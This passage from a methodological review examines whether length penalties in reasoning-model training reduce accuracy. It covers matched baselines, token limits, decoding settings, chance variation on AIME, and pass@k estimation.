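Gao and colleagues' results for the 1.5B model show how much the measured change in accuracy depends on the baseline. The table gives accuracy, with mean tokens in brackets, followed by the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each baseline to the model trained with a 4,000-token budget.

| 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math |
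|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 29.2% (16,757) | 23.5% (16,578) | 71.6% (9,957) | 32.0% (8,212) |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 42.2% (12,902) | 28.2% (13,985) | 81.9% (8,044) | 35.2% (8,306) |
| 4,000-token budget | 31.4% (3,991) | 26.1% (3,771) | 80.9% (2,561) | 35.2% (2,943) |
| Change from distilled model | +2.2 | +2.6 | +9.3 | +3.2 |
| Change from unpenalised training | −10.8 | −2.1 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

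(The AMC loss of 0.9 comes from unrounded scores.)

The penalised model used 64 to 77% fewer tokens than the distilled model and was more accurate on all four benchmarks, so by that comparison shortening seems not to have reduced accuracy. It scored 10.8 points lower on AIME 2024 than the model that had reinforcement learning without a penalty. On AMC, the penalised model kept about 90% of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, compared with just over half on AIME 2025 and about a sixth on AIME 2024.

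With a tighter budget of 2,000 tokens, the choice of baseline matters on AMC too. The model scored 73.1%, 1.5 points above the distilled model and 8.8 points below the unpenalised one.

Even the second comparison isn't fully matched, because the penalised model was trained with successively smaller budgets on top of earlier reinforcement learning. If the baseline could still have improved with more training, the true loss is larger than 10.8 points. Other results suggest that it could. Gao and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model further with Arora and Zanette's milder reward, and it ended 2.2 points above the baseline on AIME 2024 and 2.5 above on AIME 2025, with outputs about a fifth to a quarter shorter. The extra training is a likely cause, though the shorter outputs may also have helped by reaching the token limit less often. A run of the same length without any penalty would separate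 the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always shorten outputs. It lengthened the 7B model's outputs by 9% on AIME 2024, 14% on AIME 2025, 18% on AMC and 31% on Minerva Math. For that model, comparing with the distilled version understates both the compression and the accuracy loss. The unpenalised 7B model was also less accurate than the distilled one at token limits below 8,000, so it is a demanding baseline only at higher limits.

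### Why distilled models get shorter without a penalty

In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the excess length to imitation. A model that learns by imitation has to predict every token of an example, and the token that ends the output is only one among thousands, so training gives no special weight to learning when to stop. In a 1.5B model trained on long DeepSeek outputs, they found that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers. One output contained the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times, and reached the length limit without an answer.

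The models were often close to stopping. At the end of 87.5% of repeated blocks, the end-of-output token was among the five most likely next tokens. In reinforcement learning, an output that loops until it hits the limit gets no reward, so training discourages looping even if the reward doesn't depend on length. Outputs did become shorter during Zhang and colleagues' training runs without a length penalty.

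Arora and Zanette measured this effect with a control run that matched their penalised runs except that it had no penalty (α = 0). On AIME, their α = 0.2 model's outputs were about 30% shorter than the original 7B model's but only 22% shorter than the control's, so roughly a third of the reduction would have happened without the penalty.

In this experiment, the accuracy loss on AIME is smaller when measured against the matched baseline. The α = 0.2 model scored 2.4 points below the original model but only 0.4 points below the matched baseline. Training for 100 steps of 32 problems each was apparently too short to raise the 7B model's AIME accuracy, so there was no gain for the penalty to cancel.

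The drawback of stronger penalties is clearer on the training problems. The models with stronger penalties cut their tokens by up to half and ended with about the same accuracy they started with, while those with weaker penalties became more accurate. A model whose accuracy "held steady" during training may therefore have missed an improvement it would have made with a weaker penalty.

### The case against blaming the penalty

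Liu and colleagues instead argue from the DLER experiments that accuracy falls because researchers optimise badly, and that even the simplest penalty, a training budget, does no harm if the optimisation is sound. They identify three problems and fix each one.

The first is noise in the advantages. When a budget cuts off many rollouts, rewards within a group vary more. Liu and colleagues measured an average variance at the start of training of 0.29 with a 16,000-token budget and 0.40 with a 4,000-token budget. They show that noisier rewards bias GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation estimated from only a few rollouts. To correct this, they subtract the group mean as usual but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

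A shared divisor also reduces the weight of rare successes. In a group of 16, GRPO gives a lone correct rollout an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each correct rollout when half the group succeeds. A shared divisor lowers that ratio from 3.9 to 1.9. This should help on hard problems, where the rare rewarded rollouts tend to be unusually short.

The second problem is that the model's output becomes less varied. GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, normally to 1.2 times its old value, and a token that exceeds the limit drops out of the update. Only about 1% of tokens were affected, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses when it switches to a different approach. Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28, and the output stayed varied.

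The third is wasted problems. Early in training, all 16 rollouts earned nothing on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they ran over the budget. Later, all 16 earned the full reward on about 40%. Liu and colleagues replaced both kinds with new problems until the batch was full. Without this step, outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens although the budget was 4,000, whereas with it they first shrank and then grew to use the budget. The step probably helps by putting more informative problems in each batch. Liu and colleagues say that without it the model had overfitted to easy problems, but a group with equal rewards has zero advantages and so hardly affects the update.

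The table shows accuracy before and after this training, with compression in brackets. Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B, a stronger reasoning model from NVIDIA, with a larger budget of 6,000 tokens.

| Model | MATH | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled | 84.3 → 87.0 (70%) | 62.0 → 70.5 (77%) | 38.4 → 43.6 (73%) | 44.1 → 48.3 (78%) | 29.8 → 34.4 (79%) |
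| 7B distilled | 93.6 → 94.2 (59%) | 82.9 → 84.4 (66%) | 49.8 → 53.9 (60%) | 58.2 → 60.5 (71%) | 55.4 → 55.6 (76%) |
| Nemotron-8B | 95.4 → 95.0 (40%) | 88.3 → 88.5 (54%) | 52.4 → 54.3 (44%) | 64.3 → 65.6 (58%) | 66.4 → 63.5 (61%) |

Both distilled models improved on every benchmark while writing far less, and much of the omitted text was of little use. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's average wrong answer shrank from 736 paragraphs to 131, and its average correct answer from 245 to 108. Its accuracy was almost unchanged, and nearly four fifths of the reduction in length came from wrong answers.

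### How far the DLER results support the argument

There is good evidence that optimisation matters. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model twice with the same budget and problems, once with GRPO's usual division and once with batch-wide division. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling in the first run. In the second, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points higher at about the same length. A comparison with Gao and colleagues' 7B model, which had the same 4,000-token budget, also supports this. The DLER 7B model scored 7.3 points higher on AIME 2024 with slightly shorter outputs.

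The DLER experiments don't show whether the penalty itself is harmless, because their baselines are the original models and other teams' penalised ones. Liu and colleagues don't report a model trained with the same three fixes and no budget, which might have gained much more. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the distilled models started from almost the same AIME 2024 scores as in the DLER tests, and after reinforcement learning without a penalty they scored about 8 and 11 points higher than the DLER models. These gaps are too large to ignore, but they are only a rough guide because the training problems and schedules differed.

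The Nemotron-8B result also fits the view that gains from training can hide a loss. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model gained 4.6 points and the 7B model gained 0.2, while Nemotron-8B, the strongest before training, lost 2.9. Liu and colleagues blame the public training problems, which they think are too easy for a model this strong. That is plausible, and it would mean that training could add little accuracy. To repair the loss, they took the largest 25% of the weight changes, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 returned to 66.7%, but outputs grew from 3,867 tokens to 5,013.

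Two further experiments suggest that a trade-off remains after the fixes. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model for another 150 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens on problems it solved at least half the time and 4,000 on the rest. Outputs on AIME 2024 shrank by another 11% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points, while accuracy on MATH hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also combined their fixes with several other penalties, including Laser. None of these beat the plain budget on both accuracy and length, and each improved one only by worsening the other. They write that "a trade-off always exists".

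### A penalty that falls on the least useful steps

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a length penalty can cause almost no loss of accuracy, because its experiment included a version without the penalty. Its method, SWAP, directs the penalty at the parts of an output that contribute least.

SWAP divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it measures how probable the model considers the correct answer, and the rise in the logarithm of that probability is the step's gain, g. If a correct rollout is longer than the median correct one in its group, it receives a total penalty of

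P = λ · (length − median) / median

SWAP spreads this total over the steps in proportion to e^(−g/τ), where g is the step's gain and τ sets how strongly the gain matters. For example, if the median is 4,000 tokens, a rollout has 6,000, and λ and τ are both 1, the total penalty is 0.5. If the rollout had only two steps, with gains of 0 and 2, the first would get a penalty of 0.44 and the second 0.06. Steps that raise the probability above its previous best also get a separate reward.

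The gains do seem to identify useful steps. When Li and colleagues deleted a high-gain step from a correct output and let the model continue, accuracy fell by 11.6 points. It fell by 5.5 points when they deleted a random step and by 1.3 points when they deleted a low-gain one.

They then trained the 1.5B distilled model with several versions of the reward. The first row below is the matched baseline, which had the rewards for correctness and useful steps but no length penalty. The other rows give compression and the change in points relative to this baseline. The static version penalizes every step by the same amount, and the uniform version spreads P evenly.

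| Penalty | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 77.2% | 32.5% | 24.4% |
| Uniform | 20%, +0.7 | 17%, +0.6 | 18%, +0.4 | 19%, +1.0 |
| SWAP | 38%, +0.8 | 37%, +1.1 | 39%, +1.5 | 39%, −1.1 |
| Static | 51%, −2.0 | 54%, −4.4 | 59%, −7.3 | 64%, −3.8 |

SWAP shortened outputs by almost the same percentage on all four benchmarks, and accuracy fell only on AIME 2025, by about 1 point. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that shortening necessarily reduces accuracy on hard problems. The static penalty shortened outputs by more than half and showed the usual pattern of larger losses on AIME than on MATH500.

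However, the baseline was also under some pressure to shorten its outputs. Every run cut rollouts off at 12,000 tokens, which acts as a loose training budget on hard problems, since the distilled model averaged 12,571 tokens on AIME 2024 in the same tests. The baseline's outputs were already about a third shorter than the distilled model's, so SWAP may have lost little accuracy only because the shortening that hurts accuracy had already happened.

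Another run rewarded correctness and penalized the length of the whole output, without the step rewards. Relative to the distilled model, its accuracy fell 3.9 points on MATH500, from 83.4% to 79.5%, and rose 3.1 points on AIME 2024, from 26.7% to 29.8%. This apparent reversal of the usual pattern may reflect other differences between the benchmarks, since outputs shrank by 68% on MATH500 but 50% on AIME 2024, and the distilled model had more to gain on AIME from training. On AIME 2025, the trained model lost 1.4 points.

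Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, and for that model they included GRPO without a penalty. The table gives the change in points from the original model, then from the GRPO model.

| Qwen3-14B | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-D | 0.0 / −0.1 | −2.6 / −3.9 | +1.5 / −3.7 | −2.5 / −3.8 |
| Laser-DE | +0.3 / +0.2 | +0.5 / −0.8 | +3.2 / −2.0 | +1.1 / −0.2 |
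| SWAP | +0.6 / +0.5 | +1.9 / +0.6 | +4.6 / −0.6 | +1.5 / +0.2 |

Both Laser variants score higher than the original model on AIME 2024 but lower than GRPO. This adds to the doubt about Laser-D's AIME gains on the distilled models. Li and colleagues retrained Laser as a rival to their own method, so its developers might have got better results. On MATH500 the choice of baseline hardly matters, since GRPO added only 0.1 points. The choice therefore matters most on hard benchmarks, where training has most to add, and comparisons with the original model tend to hide the accuracy lost by shortening reasoning.

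### Accuracy that recovers later in training

The length of training also matters for the penalised model. Wu and colleagues found that training with a length penalty has two stages. In the first, rollouts shrink quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 in their 1.5B runs, and the model's choices become less varied. In the second, length stays nearly constant while accuracy changes and often recovers. With the Laser reward and a token limit of 32,000, accuracy fell as outputs shrank and then rose again. With more rollouts per problem, the model adapted sooner and recovered faster.

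If researchers stop training near the bottom of the U, they will report a loss that further training would have reduced. Arora and Zanette's 100-step run could have ended there, since accuracy in the DLER run began to recover only at about that point. Recovery isn't guaranteed, as the stagnation and collapse under the Kimi reward showed. It also doesn't prove that the penalty has stopped lowering accuracy, because an unpenalised model might have improved over the same steps.

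Wu and colleagues report each Qwen3 model at a different point in training, from step 100 for Qwen3-8B to step 1,440 for a 4B model, and compare it with the untrained version. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose by 11.3 points for the 0.6B model and 1.3 for the 8B model. They don't explain how they chose these steps. If they tested many versions of each model and reported the best one, they would have overstated its accuracy but not that of the untrained baseline, which has only one version.

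Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, separate the two goals and alternate between phases of training for accuracy and phases of compression. During compression, they penalise only problems on which every rollout is correct, and only rollouts longer than the median. One long compression phase on MiMo-7B-RL, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that had already had reinforcement learning, gave a steady trade-off:

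| Compression steps | Shorter by | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

This model had less to gain from more reinforcement learning, so its losses probably reflect the penalty's effect on accuracy more closely than a distilled model's do. A version whose AIME accuracy had fallen by 3 points produced outputs that were 42% shorter on MATH500, where it lost 0.8 points, and 32% shorter on AIME 2025, where it lost 1.7 points.

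A later accuracy phase can recover the lost accuracy, but it also restores most of the output length. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 15 compression steps shortened outputs by 21% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. After 145 accuracy steps, accuracy had recovered and outputs were 10% shorter than at the start. A second round ended with accuracy over a point higher and outputs 3% shorter. On MiMo-7B-RL, the reduction in length shrank from 16% to 3% as accuracy rose by about a point. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the penalty stayed on and length didn't rebound, so accuracy can recover without longer outputs.

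### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of a penalty, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same problems for the same number of steps, with the penalty as the only difference. Both runs would include any improvements to the optimisation, such as the DLER fixes. The unpenalised run would need a maximum rollout length high enough that it doesn't act as a budget.

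Runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of computing time. If the penalised model's rollouts are a third as long, it could perhaps train for three times as many steps in the same computing time. Someone with limited computing time might therefore prefer to compare runs that use equal amounts of it. Comparing runs at equal steps is the better test of whether shortening lowers accuracy, ideally with both runs continuing until accuracy stops rising, so that neither is measured while still recovering.

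The rule for choosing which version to keep should also be the same for both models and use problems that aren't in the final test. Hou and colleagues kept the shortest version that had lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy. Li, Duo and colleagues stop compression when accuracy first shows a sustained decline, and they check for that decline on the same AIME exams they report. The first rule tends to select versions with larger losses than the second, so the two could give quite different results for the same training run.

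## Token limits, temperature and chance variation

Even with a perfectly matched baseline, the measured loss depends on how researchers run the test. The token limit deserves the most attention because it affects only long outputs.

### Scoring unfinished outputs

A test program normally looks for a final answer at the end of the output. If the model reaches the token limit first, the program finds no answer and marks the attempt wrong. What the test measures is therefore

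accuracy at limit L = share of attempts that are correct and no longer than L

Suppose a baseline would get 50% of attempts right with unlimited tokens, but a fifth of those correct answers run past the limit, so it scores 40%. A penalised model would get 46% right with unlimited tokens, and almost all of its correct answers fit within the limit, so it scores 45%. A real loss of 4 points looks like a gain of 5. On an easy benchmark, where neither model comes near the limit, the same test would measure the loss accurately. A low limit therefore favours the penalised model most on hard problems, where losses are expected.

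The accuracy lost to a token limit depends on how many correct outputs are long. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared correct and wrong outputs on six mathematics benchmarks. Longer outputs were more likely to be wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens, even when they finished well short of the limit. A limit may therefore cut off a large share of a weak model's outputs but lower its accuracy only slightly.

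The alternative is to stop the model at the limit and prompt it for an answer from its unfinished reasoning, as Gao and colleagues did for their frontier. This helps a model that has already found the answer and is still checking it. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, an output that would have run to 20,000 but reached the right answer after 12,000 is scored as wrong under the first rule and probably as right under the second. The baseline, with its longer outputs, should gain more from the second rule than the penalised model does. The first rule is right for someone who will use the model with a hard cap and no such prompt. The second is better for finding out whether training has damaged the model's reasoning, and a limit that hardly any output reaches is better still.

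### ExpThink and a limit of 16,384 tokens

In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all their models with a limit of 16,384 tokens and marked unfinished outputs wrong. Their method, like HAPO, keeps a record of the model's shortest correct answer to each training problem. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the record and 0.5 otherwise, and a wrong answer earns 0. They divide advantages by the number of correct rollouts in the group instead of by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, a single correct answer that earns 1 gets an advantage of 0.94. If all 16 are correct and half earn 1, each of those gets only 0.016. A rare correct answer to a hard problem therefore influences training much more than a short answer to an easy one.

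Accuracy rose on both MATH500 and AIME 2024 for all three models, while outputs shrank by 66 to 86% on MATH500 and by 48 to 62% on AIME. The table also lists scores for the same original models from other researchers' tests. The scores for the distilled models come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who allowed 32,768 tokens, and the score for Qwen3-8B comes from Tu and colleagues.

| Model and benchmark | Original, 16,384 limit | ExpThink, 16,384 limit | Original, other tests |
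|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled, MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| 7B distilled, MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| 1.5B distilled, AMC 2023 | 62.0 | 65.8 | 71.5 |
| 7B distilled, AMC 2023 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 91.5 |
| 1.5B distilled, AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 |
| 7B distilled, AIME 2024 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 61.7 | 65.6 | 77.3 |

The Qwen3-8B row is the most worrying. Gao and colleagues, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, got within about 2 points of the 77.3%. Compared with 77.3%, the penalised model's 65.6% is a loss of nearly 12 points rather than a gain of 4. A higher limit would probably raise the penalised model's score very little, because its outputs averaged only 4,581 tokens. The original Qwen3-8B's outputs are much longer, averaging 17,900 tokens on AIME 2025 in Wu and colleagues' tests, which is above Bian and colleagues' limit.

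The distilled models' AIME scores are about the same in both sets of tests, which fits the finding that very long outputs are mostly wrong. However, their AMC scores are 10 to 13 points lower in Bian and colleagues' tests. The token limit can't be the main reason, because a limit that doesn't lower AIME scores should not lower scores that much on an easier exam with shorter outputs. The software, the wording of the problems or the answer checking must also differ, so it is unsafe to attribute the whole MATH500 gap to the limit.

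Bian and colleagues also divided MATH500 into fifths by the length of the original 1.5B model's outputs, with 100 problems in each.

| | Shortest | Second | Third | Fourth | Longest | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 93% | 96% | 87% | 41% | 82.2% |
| ExpThink | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 52% | 83.0% |
| Compression | 60% | 67% | 62% | 67% | 73% | 67% |

The penalised model's whole gain comes from the longest fifth. On the other 400 problems, it scores about 2 points lower than the original. Bian and colleagues note that on the hardest problems many of the original model's outputs hit the token limit and failed, and they credit the penalised model with finding more direct solutions. Both explanations may be true. A run with a higher limit would show how many of the 59 failures were due only to the limit.

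The results by fifth are also less informative than they look. They rest on one answer per problem, so chance could account for either the 11-point gain or the 7-point loss. There may also be a selection effect. Wrong answers tend to be long, so sorting problems by the length of the original model's outputs puts many of its unlucky attempts in the last fifth and its lucky ones in the others. If the same outputs were used for both sorting and scoring, a second run of the unchanged original would probably have scored higher on the last fifth and lower on the rest.

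Comparing Bian and colleagues' own 1.5B models with each other avoids most of these problems, because these models all write fairly short outputs. They differ only in the training reward for a correct answer that is too long.

| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH500: accuracy | MATH500: tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
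| 0.5 (ExpThink) | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

Lowering the reward from 0.7 to 0.5 shortened AIME outputs by 29% and reduced accuracy by 7 points. On MATH500, it shortened outputs by 40% and reduced accuracy by 2.6 points. This is the usual pattern of larger losses on the harder benchmark, although the same results show gains on every benchmark when compared with the original model at the same token limit. With harsher penalties, the MATH500 losses grow to match those on AIME, as they did with other strong penalties.

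### Limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens

Wu and colleagues tested each version of their 1.5B model at limits of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. They drew eight answers per problem and plotted accuracy throughout training.

The token limit can reverse a ranking. The model trained with the Kimi reward led at 2,000 tokens but, as described earlier, fell behind at 32,000. Researchers who tested at only one of these limits would reach opposite conclusions about the reward depending on which limit they chose.

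At the 2,000-token limit, the ranking mostly reflects how often each model's outputs finish within the limit. Almost none of the original model's AIME 2025 outputs did, and its accuracy was close to zero, so any penalty would look like an improvement. Scores never rose far above 15% at 2,000 tokens, but were mostly between 18% and 28% at 32,000. On programming problems, the Kimi model again led at 2,000 tokens but was comparable with the others at higher limits.

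An experiment with Qwen3-0.6B gave a similar result. Instead of using a fixed target length, Wu and colleagues set the target so that the longest tenth of correct rollouts always received no reward. Outputs became shorter and accuracy improved at a 4,000-token limit, but at 32,000 tokens accuracy was about the same as with a fixed target or worse. They conclude that results without the larger limits will be biased. However, the low limit is the relevant test for anyone who can use only 2,000 tokens per answer.

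### Chance variation on one exam

A short calculation shows how much a score can vary by chance. Suppose the model has a chance pᵢ of solving problem i. One attempt, scored 1 or 0, then has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 0.25, when pᵢ is one half. For the average over 30 problems with k attempts each,

variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (30²·k) ≤ 0.25 / (30k)

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of this variance. It is at most 50/√(30k) percentage points. This maximum is √2 times as large for the difference between two models tested separately. The last column gives the margin that would contain the chance error 95% of the time.

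| Samples per problem | Standard error, one model | Standard error, difference | 95% margin, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 12.9 | ±25.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.1 | ±8.0 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 3.2 | ±6.3 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 2.3 | ±4.5 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 1.6 | ±3.2 |
| 128 | 0.8 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |

These are upper limits, because real exams include problems that a model almost always or almost never solves, and those add little variance.

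*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the data to check this. It lists every score from 64 runs of each distilled model on AIME 2024. Scores ranged from 60.0% to 83.3% for the 32B model and from 36.7% to 70.0% for the 7B. The 32B model scored 60% on its fourth run and 80% on its fifth, with nothing changed in between. The standard deviation calculated from the 64 scores is 5.9 points for the 1.5B model, 6.6 for the 7B and 5.3 for the 32B. So the true errors are about 60 to 70% of those in the table.

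Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar spread with ten runs per model, and recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. They report the distilled 7B model's AIME 2024 score as 52.3 ± 6.3. The 6.3 is the standard deviation across single runs, so the standard error of the ten-run average is about 2.

More samples help only if they are independent. Zhu and colleagues also had models answer each problem 16 times with one fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. For the 1.5B and 7B models, the running average stopped changing after one or two repetitions because later answers repeated earlier ones. The 7B model's 16-sample average on AIME 2024 ranged from 41.7% to 65.0% depending on the seed. A paper that reuses one seed this way could unknowingly report an avg@16 score that is only as precise as a single run.

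Chance affects MATH500 scores much less than AIME scores. At 90% accuracy with one answer per problem, the standard error on MATH500 is at most 1.3 points for a single score and 1.9 for the difference between two. Because AIME scores vary more by chance, the largest loss or gain in any one paper is likely to be on AIME, even if shortened reasoning reduces accuracy equally on both benchmarks.

### Decoding settings, prompts and answer checking

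Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500 at temperatures from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and accuracy varied by up to 15 points. When they did the same for top-p, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, accuracy varied by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores, and a higher top-p generally improved accuracy.

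Part of this variation is chance. Testing an unchanged 7B model eleven times on AIME, with ten samples per problem each time, would typically produce best and worst scores about 6 points apart. The temperature effect is too large to dismiss as chance, but the 8-point difference for top-p may be mostly chance. The reported difference of up to 8 points in AIME 2024 scores between five computer clusters may be too, since chance alone would typically produce a spread of 4 or 5 points.

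Temperature could bias a comparison if the original and penalised models perform best at different temperatures. This is plausible because training with a length penalty changes how varied a model's choices are. Most papers test both models at 0.6, the temperature DeepSeek recommends for the original. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the settings for each model separately and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks.

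They also found that leaving out a model's chat template, the standard markers around a user's question, lowered accuracy, particularly for models trained to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues left temperature and top-p alone and varied smaller details for 20 models, with 64 samples per problem:

- Versions of the AIME problems that include or omit the code for a diagram gave scores up to 3.9 points apart. Models usually did better with the diagram.
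- Moving the instruction to reason step by step from after the question to before it changed scores by up to 3.0 points.
- Splitting the model across two processors instead of one changed them by up to 2.2 points.

The baseline for these effects was a repeat of the same test, in which 18 of the 20 models got the same AIME 2024 score to one decimal place. Two independent sets of 64 runs should differ by nearly a point on average, so the repeat probably reused the same random choices and understates chance variation. Across 20 models and two exams, I would expect the largest difference from chance alone to be nearly 3 points.

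The effect of the instruction's position is therefore doubtful. The effect of the diagrams is more credible because it usually went in the same direction.

Answer checking can matter more than any of these. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the distilled models at 52.4% and 67.3% on OlympiadBench, while the same two models scored 43.3% and 58.9% in the Laser experiments. With 675 problems, chance can't explain gaps of 8 or 9 points, and differences in grading or in the choice of problems probably do. These differences don't matter if they affect a penalised model and its baseline equally, but they mean that a penalised model from one paper can't be compared with a baseline from another.

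Grading can also bias comparisons between models within a paper. Yin and colleagues found that 1.8% of an untrained base model's answers on MATH500 were marked wrong because of their format, although the reasoning was sound. After reinforcement learning, the figure fell to between 0.4% and 0.8% in four runs. About one percentage point of the improvement therefore came from formatting, which is as large as many of the MATH500 changes reported for length penalties. Another trained model misformatted 4.4% of its answers. None of these models had a length penalty, but formatting errors could also affect the scores of a model that did.

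Testing many models in the same way removes most of these differences. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times per AIME exam, and included two versions of L1, a method that trains a model to control the length of its output. Compared with DeepScaleR, which was trained for accuracy with reinforcement learning, the L1 models scored 8 to 13 points lower on the two AIME exams, 1 to 3 points lower on MATH500 and slightly higher on Minerva Math. The AIME gaps are about four to five times their standard errors. Compared with the original distilled model, the L1 models scored only 0 to 4.3 points lower on AIME, so the size of the loss again depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

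### Other exams of the same kind

The standard errors so far are for one fixed set of 30 problems. They indicate how close a score is to the model's average over endless attempts at that exam. They don't indicate how the model would do on next year's exam, and taking more samples on the same problems wouldn't change that.

Zhu and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how much the choice of problems adds to chance variation. If the 30 problems are a random draw from all the problems that could have appeared, a single run of the 7B model measures its accuracy on such problems in general with a standard error of 9.1 points. Randomness in the answers alone would give a standard error of 6.6 points. Because the variances add, the choice of problems contributes √(9.1² − 6.6²), or about 6 points. The estimate is also about 6 points for the 1.5B and 32B models.

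Comparing two models on the same exam is safer, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. But the loss itself can still vary with the choice of problems. If a penalty lowers the chance of success by 10 points on every problem, any exam will show the same loss. If it makes three problems in 30 impossible and doesn't affect the rest, the average loss is also 10 points, but another exam might contain one such problem or six. The standard error from the choice of problems is then 5.5 points.

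With the 8,000-token budget, Qwen3-8B's accuracy losses on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 differed by 12.4 points. Random variation among the 32 answers to each problem gives that difference a standard error of at most 3.2 points, so it is very unlikely to explain the gap. But if each loss came from a few problems that went from always right to always wrong, the choice of problems would add a standard error of about 7 points, and a gap of 12 points would not be surprising.

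Training also adds variation, because two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models. Yin and colleagues trained one of their models twice and got 14.4% and 12.9% on three AIME exams combined, and 80.6% and 78.6% on MATH500. Chance variation in testing alone could produce differences of that size. Most length-penalty papers report one training run per setting, so readers can't tell how much a second run would have changed the result.

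### Reported AIME losses against their standard errors

The table applies the calculation to AIME results from earlier sections. The standard errors are the upper limits for random answers on a fixed exam.

| Result | Samples | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 7B | 64 | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| Hou and colleagues, 1.5B | 64 | −2.3 | 1.6 |
| Gao and colleagues, 7B, REO-RL, AIME 2024 | 32 | −2.3 | 2.3 |
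| Arora and Zanette, 7B, α = 0.1 | 10 | −4.4 | 4.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B, Laser-D | 16 | +5.2 | 3.2 |
| Hou and colleagues, QwQ-32B | 16 | −6.3 | 3.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR, matched baseline | 32 | −8.9 | 2.3 |
| Gao and colleagues, 7B, 4,000-token budget, AIME 2024 | 32 | −17.9 | 2.3 |

A change is usually considered unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about twice its standard error. The last two losses are well above that threshold, and QwQ-32B's is right at it. The small losses are below it, as is Laser-D's gain, although a similar gain in the 1.5B model makes Laser-D's more believable.

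The AIME scores of Arora and Zanette's 7B model vary erratically across five penalty strengths, but by about as much as chance alone would produce. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and an unchanged 7B model tested five times with ten samples per problem would be expected to give about 2.1. The AIME results are therefore consistent with penalty strength having no effect, and equally with a loss of several points.

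Wu and colleagues used eight samples per problem in their tests. With that many samples, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score, on average, 3 to 4 points above their true accuracy by chance alone. That is more than the 1.3-point gain they report for Qwen3-8B.

Some experimenters run AIME once at each checkpoint, with one rollout per problem, to check only that a length penalty hasn't ruined the model. For a model with a true accuracy of 65%, the difference between two such runs has a 95% margin of up to 24 points. Two similar scores therefore rule out a collapse but are compatible with a loss of 10 points or more. Similar scores across ten checkpoints are better evidence, roughly equal to ten samples per problem, but accuracy could still have fallen by 5 points.

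Detecting a loss of 2 points on a single AIME exam would take about 160 samples per problem for each model in the worst case, or about 85 with the spread that Zhu and colleagues observed in the 7B model. Of the papers discussed so far, only Li and colleagues' work on step credit comes close, with 128 samples. Adding exams from other years would use the same computing time better, because it would also reduce the error from the choice of problems.

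## One answer versus several attempts

The accuracy losses in the earlier sections are losses in pass@1. Someone who can sample several answers and pick out a correct one cares more about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A length penalty can raise one of these measures while lowering the other.

### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k for a problem, experimenters draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the standard unbiased estimator:

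pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
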